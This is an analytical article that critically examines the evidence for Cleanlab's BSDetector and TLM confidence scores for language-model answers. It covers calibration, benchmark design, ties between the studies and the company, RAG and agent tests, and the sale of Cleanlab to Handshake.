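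Self-judgment did badly in that study. On SVAMP's maths problems with Gemini, the best judge reached an AUROC of 0.51, hardly better than guessing, while Chen and Mueller had reported 0.839 for self-reflection on the same set with GPT-3.5 Turbo. The two studies used different prompts as well as different models. BSDetector's prompt calls for an analysis before the verdict, whereas Bouchard and Chauhan told the judge to reply with only the verdict and not to answer the question again. A model that isn't allowed to redo the sum has little basis for judging the answer. Their result is therefore weak evidence against BSDetector's self-reflection, but it suggests that self-reflection may depend heavily on the prompt.

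The study also shows that tuning a threshold doesn't guarantee accurate answers. Bouchard and Chauhan tuned a separate threshold for each question set to balance missed answers against wrongly accepted ones. Among the answers accepted using the best consistency score, 92% were right on ARC and 43% on PopQA, a set of factual questions about people, places and works. They conclude that the right threshold depends on the scoring method, the data and the relative cost of each kind of mistake.

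Later work used newer models. The NeurIPS conference version of *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models* covers four models and describes consistency scores of this type as strong baselines that are less effective when the samples vary little. For example, *DECK* (Chauhan, 2026) reports that the contradiction measure had an AUROC on TriviaQA of 0.810 with Llama 3 8B but 0.653 with GPT-4o. A customer who upgrades the underlying model may therefore get better answers and a less informative score. BSDetector's step-by-step prompt might recover some of the loss, but Chauhan sampled without it.

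In *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, Wang and Zhang (2026) compared 24 methods on four models and four dataset settings. No method did best in every case, but hybrids that combine several signals did well under most conditions. Wang and Zhang class BSDetector as a hybrid, so the problems above don't show that it is an unusually bad design.

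### Calibration measured directly

Matta and colleagues measured calibration itself, on 1,500 short factual questions from SimpleQA. They sorted the scores into 20 equal bands and compared the mean score in each band, μ, with the share of its answers that were right, acc:

error = √[ Σ (*n*ᵦ / *N*) (accᵦ − μᵦ)² ]

Here *n*ᵦ is the number of answers in band *b* and *N* is the total. With a Qwen reasoning model, the error was 0.778 when the model stated its own probability of being right and 0.251 when the score was the share of 16 samples that agreed. Agreement is therefore much better calibrated than stated confidence, which supports Chen and Mueller's decision not to ask the model for a number. But an error of 0.251 is large, roughly the gap between the delivery and refund questions in the example above.

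The agreement score also varied with a question's wording, changing by 0.163 on average when Matta and colleagues asked the model about the same fact in two phrasings. BSDetector also relies on agreement, so two customers who ask the same question in different words could get scores on opposite sides of a threshold.

They also argue that a score can be calibrated overall but wrong for every group within the data. Their formal example is the set of all wrong answers, but nobody can pick out that set in advance, so topics are a better example. If delivery and refund questions are equally common, a score of 0.825 for every answer in the opening example would be calibrated overall, but too low for one topic and too high for the other. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026), a study of how models communicate risk, found that the domain of a task could by itself change calibration, and that no domain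 made the models uniformly more or less consistent.

Evidence is thinner for long answers and for languages other than English. A long answer contains many claims but gets only one score, so a biography with a single wrong date may score nearly the same as a flawless one. Chauhan proposes scoring each claim separately but hasn't tested the idea. It is still unclear how to match claims between samples that order or phrase them differently, or which words a claim's confidence should come from. Chen and Mueller report that users of their chat application found the scores helpful on long text, but give no figures. Cleanlab's FAQ says that TLM's default settings are optimized for English and lists four alternatives to try for other languages, but doesn't say which suits which language.

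### Cleanlab's own caveats

Cleanlab's documentation qualifies the scores more than its launch post does. The FAQ calls scores below 0.7 low and scores above 0.9 high, but says this depends on the use, especially for scores in between. It also says that a correct answer may score low if the model would probably get similar questions wrong, and that an open-ended request may score low because it has no single right answer. Both warnings follow from the method. For example, five good slogans for a bakery will differ, and observed consistency counts that difference as uncertainty.

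Quality presets shift the range of scores, so the advanced tutorial recommends settling on one before choosing a threshold. The same answer can also get a different score depending on whether TLM wrote it or was given it to score. Even with every setting fixed, the score can vary between runs because it comes from several model calls whose outputs are random. Customers may not notice, because TLM stores results for up to 30 days and may return the old score for a repeated request. Cleanlab gives no figure for this variation, which matters most for answers close to the threshold.

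### Fitting the score to human ratings

Cleanlab's remedy is TLMCalibrated, a version of TLM that learns from answers people have rated. Cleanlab's tutorial *Add custom evaluation criteria for LLM outputs and calibrate trustworthiness scores* demonstrates it on trivia answers that count as good only if correct and concise. One answer is correct that the British prime minister Bonar Law was born in Canada, but it gets a rating of 0 because it is rambling.

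The tutorial measures success by Spearman's rank correlation, which is higher when good answers score above bad ones more consistently. TLM's ordinary score correlates with the ratings at 0.543. Telling TLM in the prompt that wordy answers are wrong raises the correlation to 0.585. Cleanlab then adds a separate score for conciseness and fits TLMCalibrated to the ratings, which raises it to 0.717. If half of the answers had good ratings, these correlations would correspond to AUROCs of about 0.81, 0.84 and 0.91.

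The last figure is probably too high, because the tutorial computes it on the same answers that it used for fitting. The tutorial acknowledges this in a closing note and tells users to hold out data in practice. Rank correlation, like AUROC, also ignores the size of the scores, so even Cleanlab's tutorial on calibration doesn't measure calibration. Rescaling one type of score without changing the order of the answers would leave the correlation unchanged. The rise from 0.585 to 0.717 therefore reflects the added conciseness score and whatever the fit picked up by chance, and doesn't show whether answers scored at 0.9 are good 90% of the time.

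CVS Health's *Confidence Score Calibration Demo* better demonstrates what fitting can do, though it uses token probabilities rather than BSDetector or TLM. On NQ-Open, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a mean confidence of 0.905 but was right 48% of the time. CVS Health fitted a rising step function to 1,000 graded answers and tested it on 500 others. The average gap between score and accuracy fell from 0.428 to 0.031, and one answer's score dropped from 0.981 to 0.629.

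The fitted scores were well calibrated but not very informative. Their Brier score, the mean squared difference between the score and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), was 0.233, only slightly better than the 0.250 from giving every answer a score of 0.48. Fitting a curve to one score cannot improve a weak ranking or separate answers that share a score. As *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (2026) notes, a score with four values still offers only four thresholds after recalibration. This limits what fitting could do for BSDetector's repeated errors. When all the samples match the reference answer, the score can take only about five values, one for each possible average of the two self-reflection verdicts, and fitting cannot separate right and wrong answers that have the same value.

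Differences between topics also remain a problem. According to Cleanlab's reference page, TLMCalibrated learns from earlier TLM scores and their corresponding ratings. Unless a customer adds a criterion that reflects the topic, it will fit a single relation between scores and ratings across all topics. The customer could fit a separate version for each topic, but this would require more ratings. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes an easier way to form the groups, in which the model itself labels each example with yes-or-no attributes.

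All of these remedies need graded answers, and much of BSDetector's appeal is that it works without them. Chen and Mueller argue that ordinary calibration is unavailable for language models because people may send them any prompt, so no set of test questions can represent future prompts. This argument is good for a general assistant but much weaker for a refund chatbot or a system that reads invoices, where next month's questions resemble last month's and the company can grade some of the answers.

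The number of answers a company must grade depends on how rare errors must be. Grading a hundred answers above the threshold is enough to tell 95% accuracy from 70%. To be 95% sure that fewer than 1% of the answers above the threshold are wrong, the company has to grade about 300 of them without finding an error, and repeat this for each topic where it wants that assurance. It also has to start again whenever it changes the preset or the underlying model. Without any grades, the company can still use TLM's scores to decide which answers to check first, but it can't use them to determine how many errors remain in the answers it leaves unchecked.

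## How far can Cleanlab's own benchmarks be trusted?

A company that hasn't graded its own answers usually has to judge TLM by Cleanlab's tests. Cleanlab's staff and their collaborators chose the questions, rival methods, prompts and measures in the comparisons it cites. The research paper has the same weakness, since both Chen and Mueller list Cleanlab as an affiliation. This doesn't make the results false, but it is a reason to check them, and Cleanlab has published enough numbers to allow a good deal of checking.

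### The ranking results

BSDetector's AUROC with GPT-3.5 Turbo ranged from 0.769 on CSQA to 0.951 on GSM8K. Plain repeated sampling and self-reflection both scored lower on every dataset. BSDetector also had the highest AUROC on all four datasets with text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model for which Chen and Mueller could test token probabilities as well.

Athalye and colleagues tested TLM with GPT-4 in April 2024. Goh, Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with other models that September in *Automatically detecting LLM hallucinations with models like GPT-4o and Claude*. The comparison methods were token probabilities and self-evaluation, in which the model rates its confidence in its own answer. The figures are AUROC scores.

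| Question set | GPT-4: token probabilities | GPT-4: self-evaluation | GPT-4: TLM | GPT-4o: token probabilities | GPT-4o: self-evaluation | GPT-4o: TLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.704 | 0.623 | 0.812 | 0.640 | 0.574 | 0.817 |
| ARC | 0.755 | 0.659 | 0.861 | 0.815 | 0.686 | 0.850 |
| SVAMP | 0.943 | 0.793 | 0.973 | 0.612 | 0.589 | 0.788 |
| GSM8K | 0.883 | 0.868 | 0.994 | 0.424 | 0.504 | 0.659 |
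| Medical diagnosis | 0.614 | 0.654 | 0.711 | 0.730 | 0.596 | 0.722 |

TLM's lead is fairly steady. Counting GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, which the September post also covers, TLM beats its rivals in 34 of 35 comparisons. The exception is medical diagnosis with GPT-4o, where token probabilities are ahead by 0.008. That gap is trivial, but Cleanlab claims a win "across all datasets and LLM models". Another exception appears in the post's second measure, the accuracy of the 80% of answers with the highest scores. With GPT-4o mini on GSM8K, that accuracy is 84.2% for self-evaluation and 82.1% for TLM.

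Goh and colleagues don't explain their odd GSM8K results with GPT-4o. TLM's AUROC was 0.994 with GPT-4 and 0.913 with GPT-4o mini, but only 0.659 with GPT-4o, and token probabilities were worse than chance at ranking GPT-4o's answers. GPT-4o may have repeated its errors consistently. Or the marking may have counted some correct answers as wrong because of their format, in which case no detector could have found those "errors".

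### How much of the gain is reasoning?

Some of BSDetector's lead comes from a handicap on a rival sampling method, self-consistency. That method was designed for step-by-step reasoning, but Chen and Mueller ran it without a prompt asking for such reasoning, while BSDetector's own sampling prompt does ask for it.

Cleanlab's ablation, which removes the prompt from BSDetector, allows a fairer comparison with plain sampling. Without the prompt, BSDetector still leads by 0.18 on GSM8K (0.29 with it), 0.08 on CSQA (0.19), 0.21 on SVAMP (0.26) and 0.10 on TriviaQA (0.13). The prompt accounts for more than a third of the lead on GSM8K and more than half on CSQA, but only about a fifth on SVAMP and TriviaQA. BSDetector's advantage is real but smaller than it looks, and the paper includes no test of plain sampling with the same prompt.

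The accuracy results have the same problem, and it is worse there. Choosing the most trusted of five answers raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy on GSM8K by 23 points, but only to about the level of a single answer with step-by-step prompting. When Chen and Mueller also used that prompt for the candidate answers, choosing among them raised accuracy from 71% to 73% on GSM8K, 74% to 76% on CSQA, 78% to 83% on SVAMP and 75% to 79% on TriviaQA. These gains of two to five points are a much better guide to what the score contributes than the 23-point gain. A simple majority vote among the candidates might have done as well, but Chen and Mueller do not report one.

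TLM's accuracy results with GPT-4 look similar. TLM raised accuracy from 46.5% to 55.6% on GSM8K, but by no more than one point on any of the other four sets. GPT-4 was a much stronger model than GPT-3.5 Turbo, yet 46.5% is about what GPT-3.5 Turbo scored without reasoning. The maths answers that Athalye and colleagues print as examples are also bare numbers. GPT-4 therefore probably answered without showing its working. Asking for the working might have raised accuracy more than TLM did, but their main results don't include that test.

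Not every mistake in Cleanlab's benchmark reports favours its product. Athalye and colleagues say that TLM cuts GPT-4's errors by up to 10%, but their table implies a 17% cut on GSM8K, where the share of wrong answers falls from 53.5% to 44.4%.

### Computation and tuning

The methods Cleanlab compared with TLM also used less computation. Self-evaluation takes one extra call and token probabilities take none, while TLM's default setting calls the model repeatedly. The comparison is fine for a customer who only wants to know which method finds more errors, but it doesn't show that TLM uses its extra calls well. A fairer comparison would include an average of ten self-evaluations, or semantic entropy, which ranked near the top in the CVS Health study. Cleanlab's main results for TLM include neither. They also leave out BSDetector itself, so readers can't tell how much the signals Cleanlab added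 to BSDetector contribute.

Cleanlab seems to have treated its rivals better in tuning. Goh and colleagues tried several prompts and rating scales for self-evaluation and kept the one that worked best. In later tests, Cleanlab's researchers repaired a rival's software and chose the stronger version of another. Chen and Mueller picked BSDetector's step-by-step prompt because it worked best, but their evidence for that comes from the same four question sets as their headline results, and they mention no separate data for tuning. The risk of overfitting is modest, since they made few choices and kept them the same for every set.

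### "3x greater precision"

Cleanlab claims in its FAQ that TLM detects wrong RAG answers with "3x greater precision" than scores such as those from RAGAS, a popular toolkit for testing RAG systems. RAGAS's faithfulness score is the fraction of an answer's claims that the retrieved documents support.

The comparison with RAGAS comes from Goh, Auner and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Hallucination Detection Methods in RAG*. They tested TLM, RAGAS, self-evaluation and two measures from another toolkit, DeepEval, all with GPT-4o mini as the underlying model. TLM did best on each of the four datasets, which covered company accounts, medical abstracts, research on Covid-19 and Wikipedia articles.

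The threefold figure can't refer to AUROC, the measure used in that study, because AUROC can't exceed 1 and guessing already gives 0.5. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are wrong, and it depends on the threshold and on how common errors are. A detector that flags answers at random has a precision equal to the overall error rate. Precision can't exceed 1 either, so TLM can triple the precision of a rival that is no worse than random only if at most a third of the answers are wrong. Cleanlab gives no threshold, error rate or calculation for the claim in the FAQ or the text of the study.

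Goh and colleagues used four of the six datasets in a collection called HaluBench and dropped the other two because they had found significant errors in the answer keys. They may well have been right to drop them, but their table of software failures includes one of the dropped sets, RAGTruth, so they had run at least RAGAS on it. RAGAS failed to return a faithfulness score for only 0.7% of the RAGTruth examples, compared with 58.9% on the Wikipedia questions and 83.5% on the company accounts. Publishing results for the dropped sets as well would have shown whether leaving them out changed the ranking. Goh and colleagues did also test a repaired version of RAGAS that almost never failed, though the repair hardly improved its detection of errors on the company accounts.

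The study also tests RAGAS on a task it wasn't designed for. An answer that faithfully repeats an outdated refund policy should get a high faithfulness score, but the study counts the answer as an error. Cleanlab argues that users care whether the answer is correct, not whether it matches the documents. That is a good reason to prefer a correctness score, but it doesn't mean RAGAS measures faithfulness badly.

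*Real-Time Evaluation Models for RAG* (Sardana and Mueller, 2025), a second RAG comparison, is less one-sided. It compares TLM with a language-model judge and three models trained to evaluate answers: HHEM, Prometheus 2 and Lynx. TLM led alone on two of the six datasets. On the other four, Sardana and Mueller call it joint best with either the judge or Prometheus 2. They fairly left out Lynx's results on four datasets because Lynx had been trained on them. But this means Lynx's average covers only two datasets and isn't comparable with the others' averages over six.

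This study, *Real-Time Evaluation Models for RAG* (2025), has ties to Cleanlab, though its preprint could easily pass for an outside test. Sardana is the preprint's only listed author and gives only San Jose State University as an affiliation. Mueller is a co-author on the version on Cleanlab's website, and Cleanlab hosts the code. Sardana also published one of the six datasets under Cleanlab's name on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, according to Sardana's profile there. The website version cites "one previous study" and "another study" in TLM's favour, both by Cleanlab.

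### A test on Cleanlab's own data

Companies often ask a language model to fill in named fields, such as the date and total of an invoice, instead of writing prose. In *LLM Structured Output Benchmarks are Riddled with Mistakes*, released on 5 December 2025, Goh and Mueller criticised the public datasets used to test such structured outputs and released four of their own, including corrected versions of two they had criticised.

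A week later, Goh and Mueller (2025) used the same four datasets to compare error detectors in *Real-Time Error Detection for LLM Structured Outputs*. They report that TLM's scores for whole documents had the highest AUROC on every dataset, whichever of five models produced the outputs. They put TLM's advantage at "25% greater precision/recall" without showing how they calculated it.

Cleanlab therefore supplied the detector, the questions and the answer key. Correcting wrong answer keys is useful, but Goh and Mueller say only that they found the errors using "frontier models and Cleanlab", not which of Cleanlab's tools they used. If the tool scores answers much as TLM does, it will flag the keys that TLM would also score low. Those keys get corrected, while wrong keys that the tool doesn't flag stay in place, and TLM's scores are counted as right when they agree with them. Having people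 check a random sample of keys, flagged or not, would show how large this effect is.

At least one of the datasets may be small. On the insurance claims, each of the five models got every field right in 30%, 33.3% or 40% of the documents, which would fit a set of 30 documents or a multiple of 30. With 10 correct outputs and 20 wrong ones, an AUROC of 0.8 has a standard error of about 0.09, so a lead of 0.1 could be due to chance.

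The same comparison contains Cleanlab's best evidence on whether TLM does better only because it uses more computation. One rival method made a separate judging call for every field and used more tokens than TLM, but Goh and Mueller report that TLM was still better at detecting incorrect fields. Both methods ran on GPT-4.1 mini, so TLM's lead over this rival came from neither more tokens nor a better model.

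### Tests on agents

Tau²-Bench tests AI agents that serve simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. In *Automated Hallucination Correction for AI Agents* (December 2025), Huang and Mueller tried two procedures and reported that TLM cut failures on the benchmark by up to 50%.

In the first, the agent hands the customer to a person as soon as one of its messages scores below a threshold. Huang and Mueller calculate the failure rate only for the conversations the agent kept. Suppose an agent fails in 20 of 100 conversations and hands over 40, including 14 of the failures. It then fails in 6 of the remaining 60, so its failure rate halves from 20% to 10%. But 26 customers whom the agent would have served correctly have also gone to a person, and the failure rate doesn't reflect this. Huang and Mueller also write that lower thresholds reduced failures more, "as expected".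 That looks like a slip, because with a lower threshold the agent hands over fewer conversations, which should normally reduce failures less.

In the second procedure, the agent rewrites any low-scoring message after reading TLM's explanation, and keeps the new version if it scores higher. This is better evidence because the results include every conversation. It also worked when the agent ran on GPT-5 and the scorer on the smaller GPT-4.1 mini. However, Huang and Mueller describe no control in which the agent rewrites random messages or has to check its work without TLM's help, so some of the gain may come from having a second try. They don't compare TLM with any other detector in either procedure.

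Any errors in Tau²-Bench's answer keys may also affect these results. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page for the original τ-bench, its predecessor, says that 24 of the 50 airline tasks have known faults in their grading or instructions. Tau²-Bench may have fixed them.

The headline figures from an earlier agent test have a similar problem. In *Benchmarking real-time trust scoring across five AI Agent architectures*, Lim and Mueller (2025) withheld answers that scored below 0.8 and reported between 10.0% and 56.2% fewer wrong answers, depending on the type of agent. But withholding half of all answers at random would also halve the number of wrong ones. The reductions can't be judged without the number of correct answers lost, which Lim and Mueller plot separately.

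Cleanlab's *Automatically Reduce Incorrect LLM Responses across OpenAI's SimpleQA Benchmark via Trustworthiness Scoring* reports that over 95% of the answers TLM flagged were wrong, but TLM flagged only 2.4% of GPT-4o's answers. This result is more informative about precision than about the share of errors TLM catches. If 30% of the answers in a dataset were wrong, flagging 2.4% of the answers could catch at most 8% of the errors.

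### Peer review, known answers and open code

The first reason Cleanlab gives in its FAQ for trusting the scores is that the ACL conference published the research behind TLM. Peer review means that outside experts found BSDetector's design and experiments good enough to publish. But reviewers don't usually rerun experiments, and the paper they accepted prints no evidence for its claim that BSDetector beats plain sampling with twice as many outputs. The paper also covers only BSDetector, so its acceptance isn't evidence for the signals Cleanlab added later or for the product's benchmarks.

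A stronger defence is that Cleanlab marked each response in its 2024 question-answering tests against a known correct answer instead of asking a model to grade it. This matters because, in Chen and Mueller's own data, GPT-4 misjudged 98 of 600 trivia answers when it graded them without seeing the correct ones. Lim and Mueller did use a language model as the grader, but they gave it the correct answers, which makes grading much easier. Known answers settle most doubts about grading when a question has a single correct answer, but they don't help with summaries or advice, for which Cleanlab also recommends TLM.

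Public data and released code let others find mistakes. Cleanlab has published code for the second RAG comparison, the structured-output datasets, both agent tests and SimpleQA. It also open-sourced TLM in December 2025, so outsiders can rerun the detector without relying on a paid service that may change. This openness makes fabricated results unlikely, but it doesn't correct a weak choice of rival methods, and it helps only if someone does the checking. The CVS Health study, the closest to an outside check, covered BSDetector's components but not the combined score.

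Cleanlab's launch post also cites a customer, Steven Gawthorpe of the consultancy Berkeley Research Group, who says that TLM's scores allow 80% automation of several workflows that people used to review. This suggests that at least one buyer found the scores useful, but Gawthorpe gives no error rate for the automated work. A reader on TLM's page at Product Hunt, a site where companies announce new products, asked how Cleanlab had made sure that the scores were well calibrated. Emily Barry replied for Cleanlab by pointing to its tests on five question sets, whose main results don't measure calibration.

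### After the sale to Handshake

Handshake bought Cleanlab mainly for its people, TechCrunch reported (Temkin, 2026, *AI data labeler Handshake buys Cleanlab, an acquisition target of multiple others*). Nine employees, including Mueller and the other two founders, were to join Handshake's research organisation, according to the story. Northcutt describes the team's "singular focus" there as producing data to train leading AI models, which is a different business from scoring their answers.

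The sale may weaken the commercial motive behind future TLM benchmarks, but it also makes the same team less likely to produce any. The newest models in Cleanlab's December 2025 tests were GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which have since been overtaken. Cleanlab's *Core functionality for TLM*, the download page for the opened code, still listed version 0.0.3 in May 2026, though a low version number doesn't show whether anyone maintains the code. Customers who want to know how TLM performs with current models will probably have to run the tests themselves.
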